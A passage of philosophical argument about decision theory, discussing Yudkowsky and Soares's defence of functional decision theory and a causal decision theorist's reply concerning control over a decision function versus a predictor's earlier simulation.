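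Yudkowsky and Soares also use the point to defend FDT. A deterministic agent can take only one act, just as a function can have only one output for a given input. So they say that anyone who denies that agents can control the output of their decision function must also deny that agents can control their bodies. The two cases are not quite parallel, because an agent's deliberation causes her hand to move but doesn't cause the result of the predictor's simulation, which finished before she began. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that they never claimed it did, and that she need only recognise that the same reasoning leads to the same conclusion in her and in the simulation. A believer in R_CDT can accept this and still hold that the agent is now deciding only what to do with her hand.
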